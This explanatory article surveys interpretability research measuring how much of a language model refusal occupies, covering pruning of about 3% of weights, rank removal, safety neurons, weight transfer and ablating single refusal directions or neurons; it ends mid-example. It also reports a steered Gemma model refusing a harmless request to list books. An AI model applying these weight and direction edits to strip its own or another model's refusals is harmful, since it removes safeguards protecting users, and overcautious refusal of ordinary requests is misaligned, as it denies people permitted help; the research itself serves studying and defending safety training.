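# Measuring how much of a neural network a safety-relevant behavior occupies

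## What does it mean for a behavior to occupy part of a network?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a modest model has several billion of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how those numbers produce the behavior a user sees. Some of this research tries to measure a behavior's footprint, which is the share of the network that the behavior involves. Published estimates for refusal alone range from one direction among thousands to about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the ranks, and much of the variation comes from what researchers chose to count.

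Most measurements in this area concern refusal, sycophancy and deception. Refusal means declining a request, usually because the model treats it as harmful. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, as when a model drops a correct answer because the user objects to it. Deception means making statements meant to mislead. It is the hardest of the three to measure, because a false sentence looks the same whether the model lacked the right answer or had it and gave another. Researchers have to separate those cases before they can measure how much of the network deception occupies.

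One reason to measure how much of a network a behavior occupies is that safety training seems fragile. In safety fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further so that it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves more safely. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argue in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that current methods are brittle. If refusal depends on only a small part of the network, that would partly explain the brittleness. A small edit, or ordinary further training that happens to disturb that part, could remove refusal and leave the rest of the model working.

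A developer who knew where refusal is located in a network could also try to protect it, for instance by freezing the relevant weights during later training, or could edit it directly. An auditor who wants a warning when a model is about to mislead someone needs to know which part of the network to monitor. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the location as a standard first step for all such work. It also cautions that a component with a strong effect on a behavior may be a small piece of the mechanism, and that finding it does not guarantee control.

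### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current chatbots are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called a vector. The length of the vector is the model's width. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, has a width of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

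vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues unroll the equation to show that the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added (like most accounts, theirs leaves out a rescaling step). A researcher can therefore remove one contribution and see what changes.

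Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token to another, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works within a single token's vector. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's vector, and an MLP combines them into the idea of that particular bridge. Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons in every layer.

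"Neuron" has several meanings in the literature. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but uses it for the hidden units of the MLP. Some papers use it for a single weight. Here a neuron is an MLP hidden unit together with all the weights that feed it and carry its output. In the Llama design, two rows of weights read from the residual stream and one column writes back to it, so a neuron in a model of width 4,096 has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights.

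Most of a model's weights are in these layers. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives the approximate number of weights per layer in the standard Llama design as 4d² + 3dm, where d is the width and m is the number of MLP neurons. Llama 3 8B has slightly fewer than this formula gives, about 218 million per layer, because its attention heads share some of their matrices in groups of four.

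Weights stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, and they change with every token. Some footprints count weights and others describe activations, which is the first reason the figures are hard to compare.

### Directions, subspaces and ranks

Suppose a residual stream had only two numbers, so that every activation was a point on a sheet of paper. A direction is an arrow of length 1 on that sheet, and it doesn't have to line up with either axis. In the hidden layer of an MLP, each axis corresponds to a neuron and has its own meaning, but no operation in the residual stream singles out the axes, as Barez and colleagues explain. So a property such as "this request is harmful" may lie along a slanted arrow that involves every coordinate a little.

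The usual way to find such an arrow is the difference in means. Run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

v = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

u = v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of v, and u is v scaled to length 1. If the harmful requests average (5, 3) and the harmless ones average (2, −1), then v = (3, 4), |v| = 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8).

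The arrow captures whatever separates the two sets on average, which may include topic or wording as well as harm, so the choice of sets matters. Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful with harmless instructions, whereas Barez and colleagues' general recipe for a refusal direction contrasts prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it should answer. These will often be the same prompts, but they don't have to be.

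With a direction in hand, a researcher can do two things to an activation x. Steering adds the direction, with a number a that sets the strength:

x′ = x + a v

Projecting the direction out removes whatever part of x lies along it:

x′ = x − (u · x) u

In the example, adding v once to the harmless average (2, −1) gives the harmful average, (5, 3). The dot product u · x measures how far x extends along u. For an activation of (2, 6), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, and projecting out u leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along u. Removing this one direction changes both coordinates.

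Several directions together span a subspace. Two arrows that do not lie on one line span a plane, and k independent arrows span a k-dimensional subspace. The formulas for a single direction extend to a subspace. Steering adds a weighted sum of the k directions, and projection subtracts the part of x that lies in the subspace. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) describes this general version, with the single direction as the case k = 1.

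The number of directions can differ from the number of separate mechanisms, because two directions at right angles can still affect each other when later layers mix them nonlinearly. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and therefore uses a stricter notion of independence than being at right angles.

The rank of a matrix, the grid of weights that turns one vector into another, is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can produce output. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) turns (1, 1) into (6, 6), a sixfold stretch, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), a twofold stretch. These two outputs point in independent directions, so the matrix has rank 2.

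Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds these stretches for any matrix and writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. Here the stronger piece has rows (3, 3) and (3, 3), and the weaker has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their strengths, 6 and 2, are the singular values.

Deleting the weaker piece changes all four weights and leaves a rank-1 matrix that keeps 90% of the original's size, measured by the sum of squared entries (36 out of 40). Setting the top-right weight to zero changes only that weight and leaves the rank at 2, so removing weights is different from removing ranks even in a matrix this small.

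### Four questions about a part

Researchers who say that a part of the network is "involved" in a behavior may have any of four findings in mind.

Saying that a behavior occupies part of a network may mean that an observer can predict the behavior from that part's activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that the probe's weights can't show this either, so testing it requires intervening on the model. A part can also influence the output even when a probe recovers little from it, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) points out. If the probe is complex, it may compute the property itself by combining information that the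 model never combines.

A stronger claim is that the part is necessary, meaning that the behavior stops when the part is removed. Researchers test this by ablation. They set the part to zero, replace it with its average value, or project it out, then see what the model can no longer do. Removing almost any part does some damage, so a fair test also compares the result with removing random parts of the same size, and checks that the model still handles ordinary tasks.

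Even then, the result is easy to misread. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. The model's performance collapses if later layers used the first copy and does not change if they used the second. The fact is still in the layer in both cases, so the ablation tests whether the model relies on the first copy, not whether it needs the fact. Jiang proposes fitting a new probe after each deletion and continuing to delete until no linear probe beats chance.

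A part of a network is sufficient for a behavior if supplying that part makes the behavior appear. In the strict definition that Barez and colleagues give, the behavior must occur when only that part is active. Steering experiments show something weaker, because they add a direction to a complete, working model, and everything downstream of the addition helps produce the result. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts a set of features as sufficient if activating them improves the model's reasoning and as necessary if suppressing them makes it worse, but notes that neither term is meant in its logical sense.

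Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to copying activations from one run of a model into another. If either of two attention heads can trigger a behavior alone, knocking out just one has no effect, so an ablation test that takes heads one at a time will miss both. If the behavior needs both heads at once, restoring just one has no effect, so a sufficiency test that takes heads one at a time will miss both. Real models contain redundant heads, including backup heads that take over when the usual head fails.

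The same guide uses an invented circuit to show how this affects a count. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the mixture into "Prize". Corrupting parts one at a time picks out the head, the neuron and the starting vectors of both words. Restoring parts one at a time in a corrupted run picks out only the neuron, because its restored activation already reflects everything computed upstream. The circuit therefore has four parts by the first test and one by the second. Neither count is necessarily the smallest possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found a minimal set.

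The remaining question is how much the weights must change to teach a model the behavior. Researchers start with a model that lacks the behavior and look for the smallest update that produces it, often using LoRA, which trains a low-rank addition to frozen weight matrices. The size of that update measures the distance between the models before and after training. A pretrained model may already have most of what flattery requires, such as a representation of the user's beliefs and the vocabulary of praise, so a tiny update could be enough to connect them. The size of the update would then be a poor measure of how much of the network flattery uses.

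### Why the units do not convert

A footprint in neurons or directions cannot be converted into one in weights the way miles can be converted into kilometers. The table shows why, using the published dimensions of Llama 3 8B.

| Unit | Number in the model | Weights that one unit involves |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | about 8 billion | 1 |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | 12,288 |
| Attention head | 1,024 | about 1 million, plus matrices shared with other heads |
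| Layer | 32 | about 218 million |
| Rank of one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 4,096 | up to all 16.8 million in the matrix |
| Direction in the residual stream | 4,096 at right angles to one another | none of its own |

One direction is 1/4,096 of the stream's dimensions, or 0.024%, but the number of dimensions is not the number of features the stream can hold. Many researchers suspect that models represent far more features in the stream than it has dimensions, by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues call this the superposition hypothesis and stress that it remains unproven in large language models.

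A direction also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of weights. Arditi and colleagues show that projecting one direction out of the whole residual stream is equivalent to a rank-one change in every matrix that writes to the stream. In Llama 3 8B, those matrices hold about 2.9 billion weights, and the change will generally alter nearly all of them. The same intervention can therefore be measured as 0.024% of the residual stream's dimensions, one rank per matrix, or over a third of the model's weights.

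The share of a matrix that a behavior occupies is also ambiguous when measured in ranks. One hundred rank-one pieces of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix make up about 2.4% of its ranks. Each piece takes two lists of 4,096 numbers to write down, so the hundred pieces take 819,200 numbers, about 4.9% as many as the matrix has entries. Deleting the hundred pieces would typically change every entry.

The share of weights a behavior occupies doesn't show how those weights are distributed across neurons. *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) lists the width and depth of Llama 2 7B, an older model, and they match those of Llama 3 8B. Three percent of Llama 2 7B's 7 billion weights is about 200 million. If those weights were packed together, they would fill about 17,000 neurons and leave the rest unaffected. If they were spread evenly, they would make up about 370 of the 12,288 weights in each neuron,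 and every neuron would count as affected.

The size of a behavior's footprint depends on the test as much as on the unit, so it can't be interpreted unless both are stated. "Refusal takes up 3% of the model" could mean that removing those weights stops refusal, that a probe can detect refusal there, or that retraining only those weights is enough to teach it. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

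## How many weights, neurons and ranks does refusal depend on?

The 3% figure comes from a removal experiment on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to find the weights that the model uses only to refuse harmful requests. When they deleted just under 3% of the weights, the model answered most harmful requests and could still handle ordinary questions. Deleting about 2.5% of the ranks in each matrix had a similar effect. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how the researchers chose what to delete.

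To separate safety from general ability (utility), the team collected examples of each. For safety, they recorded the model's refusals of 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set. For utility, they took ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset and filtered out anything related to safety. They then tested the altered models on 100 other AdvBench instructions and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases. They measured utility by average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks, where the intact 7-billion-weight model scored 0.58.

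### Scoring weights and ranks

SNIP and Wanda are pruning methods that score each weight in a network so that engineers can find weights to delete without changing the network's output much. Wei and colleagues used these scores to find the weights whose deletion would change refusals most. They call individual weights "neurons".

SNIP multiplies a weight by its gradient:

SNIP score = |weight × gradient of the loss|

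The loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to a recorded refusal, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Their product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.02, so the smaller weight matters more. The researchers averaged the scores over many examples.

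This estimate treats each weight separately and assumes that the loss changes linearly. Deleting 200 million weights at once makes those assumptions doubtful, particularly if some of the weights can compensate for others. A high score therefore only makes a weight a candidate, and testing whether refusal depends on the whole set requires deleting the whole set.

Wanda needs no gradient:

Wanda score = |weight| × size of the input that the weight multiplies

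An input's size is the L2 norm of the values it takes over the recorded responses. Under Wanda, a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 8 scores 4, and a weight of 2 with an input of size 1 scores 2. Wanda estimates how deleting a weight would change the matrix's output, whereas SNIP estimates the effect on the final response. SNIP did slightly better in early trials, so the team used it for their main result.

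The 3% figure can't show whether refusal is concentrated in a few neurons or spread across all of them. The researchers ranked each weight only against others in the same row of its matrix, so every row supplied the same share of candidates.

To study ranks, Wei and colleagues devised ActSVD, which multiplies a weight matrix by the activations recorded on a particular set of examples and applies SVD to the result. This orders the pieces of the matrix by how much they contribute to the outputs on those examples, whereas ordinary SVD orders them by how strongly they can stretch an input.

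The matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) multiplies (1, 1) by 6 and (1, −1) by only 2, so ordinary SVD ranks the (1, 1) component first. Suppose the activations during refusals are (1, 1) and (10, −10). The matrix maps them to (6, 6) and (20, −20), so ActSVD, which ranks components by how much they contribute to these outputs, puts the (1, −1) component first. A component with a small singular value can therefore account for most of the matrix's output during refusals.

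### Separating refusal from general ability

The weights that matter most in refusals are also used for many other tasks. To decline a request for help with fraud, for example, the model has to interpret the request, identify fraud as illegal and write a grammatical reply.

When Wei and colleagues simply deleted the top safety weights, accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Deleting only the top safety rank in each matrix lowered it to 0.38. Both scores are no better than random guessing, which would get about 0.375 because three of the six benchmarks offer two answers and the other three usually offer four. We can learn little from the damaged models' loss of refusal, because garbled text contains no refusal phrases and therefore counts as a successful attack.

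The researchers solved this problem for weights with a set difference. They made a safety list of the weights that scored highest on refusals and a utility list of those that scored highest on ordinary answers, then deleted only the weights that were on the safety list but not the utility list. The overlap was large. In the 7-billion-weight model, when the two lists were equally long, about 37% to 54% of the safety weights were also on the utility list, judging by how many remained after the shared weights were removed.

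Ranks need a different operation, because two directions can overlap partly. Wei and colleagues used orthogonal projection:

part to delete = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

W is the original matrix and I is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. Πˢ keeps the output directions that matter most in refusals. (I − Πᵘ) then removes any component along the directions that matter most in ordinary answers.

Suppose that the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary answers rely on (1, 0). The output (3, 4) lies entirely along the refusal direction, so deleting that direction would leave (0, 0). After the separation, deletion removes only (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0), so the coordinate that ordinary answers use is unchanged.

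### What the 3% and 2.5% measure

The table gives some of the results for the 7-billion-weight model. An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker adds to a request to get past a refusal.

| Deleted after separation | Harmful requests answered | Answered with an adversarial suffix | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 0.58 |
| 2.10% of weights | 70% | 99% | 0.53 |
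| 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 0.51 |
| 2.99% of weights | 87% | 98% | 0.52 |
| up to 96 of 4,096 ranks per matrix | 67% | 100% | 0.59 |
| up to 6 of 4,096 ranks per matrix | 71% | 97% | 0.58 |

The measured size of the footprint depends on how hard the test pushes the model to answer. With 0.86% of its weights deleted, the 7-billion-weight model still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, but it answered almost all of them when an adversarial suffix was added. Some suffixes already worked on the intact model, so the deletion doesn't explain all of those answers. The effect of deletion is clearer in the 13-billion-weight model. None of the tested suffixes worked on the intact version, and deleting under 1% of its weights raised their success rate to between 82% and 92%.

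Deleting 2% to 3% of the weights also lowered accuracy from 0.58 to between 0.51 and 0.53. Guessing scores about 0.375, so the model lost between a quarter and a third of its advantage over guessing. The paper's main comparison doesn't include random deletions of the same size. In a related experiment, randomly deleting 10% of the weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened safety, so some loss of refusal may come from general damage.

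Removing ranks preserved ordinary ability better, and the results suggest that 2.5% is an upper limit. Removing at most six ranks per matrix, or 0.15%, worked about as well as removing up to 96. But the tradeoff between removing refusal and keeping accuracy was worse in the larger model. Settings that kept accuracy at 0.60 or above made it answer only 30% to 41% of plainly worded harmful requests. One setting raised this to 91%, but accuracy fell to 0.52.

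Both figures estimate how much of the network Llama 2 uses for refusing and little else. They exclude everything that refusal shares with general ability, which is most of what a model needs in order to refuse. Refusal can also depend on weights outside the set these figures measure, since freezing that set did little to protect refusal in later fine-tuning.

Karamat and Chamon (2026) repeated the approach on the 7-billion-weight model in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* The model answered about half of harmful requests after they removed 0.19% of its weights, and 91% after they removed 2.95%. Neuron studies also tend to give low estimates. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites several that put safety in under 1% of a model's parameters.

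Wei and colleagues also tried to locate refusal by training a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. Around half of the probes were more than 95% accurate, and the least accurate reached 78%. Removing the heads with the highest scores produced fewer harmful answers than set difference did for the same loss of utility. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head is a poor guide to whether refusal depends on that head. The comparison somewhat favors set difference, because with probes the researchers could only remove whole heads, which have about two million weights each.

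Safety and utility weights overlapped less in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. Wei and colleagues measured this with intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights on both the safety and utility lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 weights that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or one third. A similar comparison of ranks gave the same pattern. Editing an MLP might therefore disturb refusal with less damage to other abilities, but the lower overlap doesn't show that the MLPs contain more of what refusal needs.

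### The rank varies from matrix to matrix

A single percentage for ranks also hides differences between the model's matrices. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) adapted ActSVD in *LSSF* to repair models that had lost their refusals during fine-tuning. They worked out how many ranks to keep for each matrix instead of using the same number for all of them.

In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the query matrix needed fewer ranks than the value matrix, and the shares of ranks kept in the two differed by more than 30 percentage points. The query matrix helps determine which tokens an attention head attends to, while the value matrix supplies the information that the head copies. The matrix with its safety information in the fewest ranks was the query matrix in shallow layers and the attention output matrix in deep layers.

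These ranks depend on a threshold that the researchers set. They squared each singular value and divided it by the sum of the squares to get its share, p. They then added up −p log p over the ranks, starting with the strongest, until they reached a chosen fraction of the full sum. The full sum is an entropy, which measures how widely the output spreads over different directions.

The choice of measure matters a lot for a matrix with singular values 6 and 2. By squared size, the stronger piece has 90% of the total and the weaker has 10%. By entropy, the stronger piece has only 29%, because −0.9 log 0.9 is about 0.095 and −0.1 log 0.1 is about 0.230. To keep half of the total, a researcher would need one rank by squared size and two by entropy.

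The method also chooses ranks from refusals alone, without subtracting the ranks that ordinary answers use. A 30-point gap between two matrices therefore shows that outputs during refusals are more concentrated for one than for the other, but not that refusal would survive losing 30% more of one matrix than of the other. Still, if the concentration varies this much, a uniform 2.5% is unlikely to be right for every matrix.

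### How many neurons can restore safety?

Deletion tests which parts of a model refusal depends on. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the opposite test, asking how many neurons they would have to supply to models with no dedicated safety training to make those models behave safely. They count each whole MLP hidden unit as one neuron.

The team made pairs of models from Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. It taught each model to follow instructions, then gave a copy safety training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The training could rescale the outputs of MLP neurons but could not change the original weights, so the team could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the other copy. Because this confined the changes to MLP neurons, we can't tell from this experiment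 whether attention would otherwise have played a part.

To choose neurons, the researchers ran both copies on the same text and compared their activations:

change score = √(average of (activation before safety training − activation after)²)

Few neurons changed much. In Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 scored above 0.1.

The researchers then used the model without safety training to generate replies. Before each new token, they ran the safety-trained copy on the text so far and copied the activations of the chosen neurons into the other model. As they added neurons, starting with those that scored highest, the replies became gradually safer. With about 20,000 neurons, the model recovered more than 90% of the trained copy's safety performance. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect.

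Those 20,000 neurons are 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma, hence the usual figure of about 5%. The percentages differ because the researchers used the same count in models with different numbers of neurons, so they don't show that safety is more concentrated in Gemma. The gradual improvement also doesn't suggest a natural boundary at 20,000.

The 90% figure also depends on how recovery is calculated. One way is to measure how much of the gap between the two copies the neurons close. By that measure, the 20,000 neurons, a small share of the total, closed the whole gap for Llama 2 on the main benchmark, BeaverTails, 97% of it for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On two other sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and JailbreakLLMs, they closed between 71% and 82%. A separate model scored how harmful each reply was, so a safe answer that wasn't a refusal could count as a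 success.

The safety-trained copy used all its other neurons and its attention heads to compute every activation that the researchers supplied. The "Nobel Peace" circuit has the same complication, since restoring a single neuron there also restored everything computed upstream of it. The 20,000 neurons can carry the safety signal into the other model, but they may not be enough to produce it.

Chen and colleagues also found that many safety neurons affect helpfulness. About 15,000 neurons were important both after training for harmlessness and after training for helpfulness. Copying their activations from a helpful model into a safe one made the safe model more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Set difference would tend to discard parts that two abilities share, so the two methods should pick out different parts of the network, even in the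 same model.

Those parts are similar in size. At 12,288 weights each, 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B contain about 246 million weights, or 3.5% of the model. The weights identified in the two experiments could still be entirely different, so the similar size doesn't confirm the 3% result.

### Moving refusal from one model to another

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took pairs of models with the same architecture, one aligned and one not. They copied some of the aligned model's weights into the same positions in the unaligned model and counted how often the hybrid refused. Because the weights themselves are copied, the hybrid runs without any computation from the aligned model.

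One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version with extra safety training. The other was Llama 3.1 8B and a safety-trained model descended from the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1. If the Llama 3.1 8B in this pair was the plain pretrained model, the copied weights included the effects of general instruction training as well as safety training.

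The researchers kept only prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered, up to 30 from each benchmark. They used the same filter to build a larger set of 100 harmful prompts for the RealSafe pair.

| Pair and prompts | Refusals with aligned attention | Refusals with aligned MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 19 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 17 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench (30) | 10 | 27 |
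| RealSafe, larger set (100) | 8 | 61 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest (30) | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench (30) | 0 | 17 |

Aligned MLPs produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as aligned attention in every comparison. But the MLPs also have about four times as many weights as attention in Llama 3.1 8B, and about seven times as many in the Qwen design. In the larger RealSafe test, aligned MLPs produced 61 refusals and aligned attention produced 8, which is close to the seven-to-one ratio of weights. On AdvBench, the ratio of refusals was well below seven to one. The Llama pair's 17 refusals against 0 are harder to explain by size alone. The experiment shows that copying the MLPs transfers most of the refusal that can be moved this way, but not that an average MLP weight matters more than an average attention weight.

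Part of what the aligned MLPs transferred was a general tendency to refuse. The RealSafe hybrid with all the aligned MLPs also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the one with aligned attention refused 2. The researchers had picked those prompts because the aligned model wrongly refused them, so the rate on everyday requests would be lower.

To find which layers refusal depends on most, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever remaining block increases refusals most. The search picked layers 8 to 11 first for both pairs on all three benchmarks.

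The individual results are less impressive than that consistency. Layers 8 to 11 never won by more than two refusals. On AdvBench, the block gave the RealSafe hybrid 10 refusals, against 9 for the next-best block. On SGXSTest, it tied with four other blocks in the RealSafe pair, and no single block produced any refusals in the Llama pair. The researchers broke such ties by counting replies that were safe without being refusals. With 30 prompts, 7 refusals is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 41%. In the larger check, the block came first again, with 13 refusals out of 100 against 11 for the runner-up.

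The larger check also gives a rough sense of how concentrated refusal is. Layers 8 to 11 contain 14% of the RealSafe model's MLP weights. Copying only these layers produced 13 refusals, about 21% of the 61 produced by copying all the MLPs. Refusal is therefore moderately concentrated in these layers, but most of the effect comes from other layers. Copying the entire second half of the network produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11.

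Chen and colleagues found a different distribution across layers. Their safety neurons were mostly in the deep layers of Llama 2 and Mistral, and in the first and last layers of Gemma. This is a reason not to treat layers 8 to 11 as the general location of refusal, though it isn't a failed replication, because the models, training methods and tests all differed.

The blocks also affect one another, so adding up their separate contributions makes little sense. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, while copying them together produced 21. Researchers who tested only single blocks would have concluded that refusal was almost absent from the MLPs.

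Adding a block could also reduce refusals of harmful requests. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid went from 24 refusals with six aligned blocks to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches had at least one such drop. Some of these drops may be noise, since the models sampled their replies with some randomness, and in the larger check the drop was only from 64 to 61. Adding the seventh block also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 23 to 33.

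### Why one neuron, 3% and 5% can all be right

At the low end, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that interfering with one MLP neuron was enough to stop most refusals across seven models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is about 0.0002% of all MLP neurons, less than one ten-thousandth of the shares that Chen and colleagues reported.

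A hypothetical model shows how such different figures could all be correct. Neuron A responds to harmful requests, and 49 other neurons turn its signal into a written refusal. Those 49 neurons also help write ordinary apologies.

- Disabling A stops every refusal, so a search for the smallest disruption finds one neuron.
- A search for weights that only refusal uses finds the weights of A and leaves out the other 49 neurons, because ordinary writing needs them.
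- In an unaligned twin, the 49 neurons don't yet respond to A. Supplying A's activation does nothing, and a researcher has to supply the activations of the other 49 to get a refusal.

The invented model refuses by the same mechanism in all three cases. The count changes because the researcher looks first for a part whose removal disables refusal, then for a part used only for refusal, and finally for enough parts to recreate it.

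The published numbers also reflect different stopping points. Wei and colleagues accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for fewer refusals, while Chen and colleagues stopped at 20,000 neurons on a smooth curve. A stricter or looser standard would have changed either figure, even with the same model. The results would contradict each other only if two teams got different answers from the same model with the same unit, test and stopping point, and none of these experiments comes close to meeting those conditions.

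For a developer worried about tampering, the most relevant measure is the smallest disruption that stops the model from refusing, because an attacker needs only one weak point. If refusal depends entirely on one neuron, a large footprint by another measure offers no protection. Training may be able to remove that weak point. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes a training method that disables the neurons a model relies on most for refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse with other neurons as well.

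## Is refusal controlled by one direction or by several?

Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals by removing one direction from the residual stream, two years before Kazemi, Chegini and Safi did so by interfering with one neuron. Arditi's group had first looked for the neurons and attention heads behind refusal. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 forum post that preceded their paper, they report that this search gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight, so they turned to directions.

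Later researchers have reported cones of refusal directions, large models that still refuse after losing one direction, and a kind of refusal that five directions together do not control. Most of these results concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues suspected that many kinds of harmful requests produce the same feature partway through the network, and that the model refuses whenever this feature is present. If so, removing the feature should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. They tested this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they found a direction to represent the feature by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones.

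The removal test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Projecting the direction out made refusals much rarer across all the model families. A separate model also judged whether the replies were unsafe, so that garbled text would not be counted as compliance.

In the addition test, the models began to refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. The researchers had picked each direction only for how well removing it stopped refusals, so they had not tuned it for this test.

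Removing the direction barely changed benchmark scores, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues later measured the same side effects in seven models. Scores for general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic moved by at most 2.6 percentage points, while TruthfulQA scores fell by 3 to 8 points.

Arditi and colleagues claim only that at least one direction passes both tests, and a better one may exist. They make no claim about what the direction represents, which could be harm, danger, or nothing a person would recognize. *Minionese* (2026) describes a reason for this caution, which is that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing.

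### Cones of refusal directions

Averaging activations is only one way to find a direction. Wollschläger and colleagues started from a random direction and improved it by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce an error. They were looking for a direction with two properties:

- Monotonic scaling: the more of the direction a researcher adds to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse.
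- Surgical ablation: projecting the direction out makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, while its behavior on harmless requests stays the same.

The resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference in means, with success rates within 2.3 percentage points of it in all seven models. They also lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average. The difference in means is therefore not the only direction that suppresses refusal, and other directions can do so with fewer side effects.

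The team then searched for entire regions in which every direction has both properties. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are n directions at right angles to one another, no λ is negative, and at least one is above zero. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of a sheet of paper. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), which would combine a push toward refusal with a push away from it.

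Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone to test how well directions inside it controlled refusal. As the number of dimensions rose, the weakest samples became much less effective, especially in small models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in their largest Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest.

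There is no sharp cutoff at five dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much worse at the fifth dimension, and choosing the best sampled direction for each prompt gave no further improvement after the fourth. Whether this model's cone counts as four- or five-dimensional depends on how many of its directions must work, and how well.

A large cone can exist even when a model has only one rule for refusing. For example, a toy model might refuse whenever the two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 5. A harmful request produces (4, 4), with a sum of 8, and a harmless one produces (1, 1), with a sum of 2.

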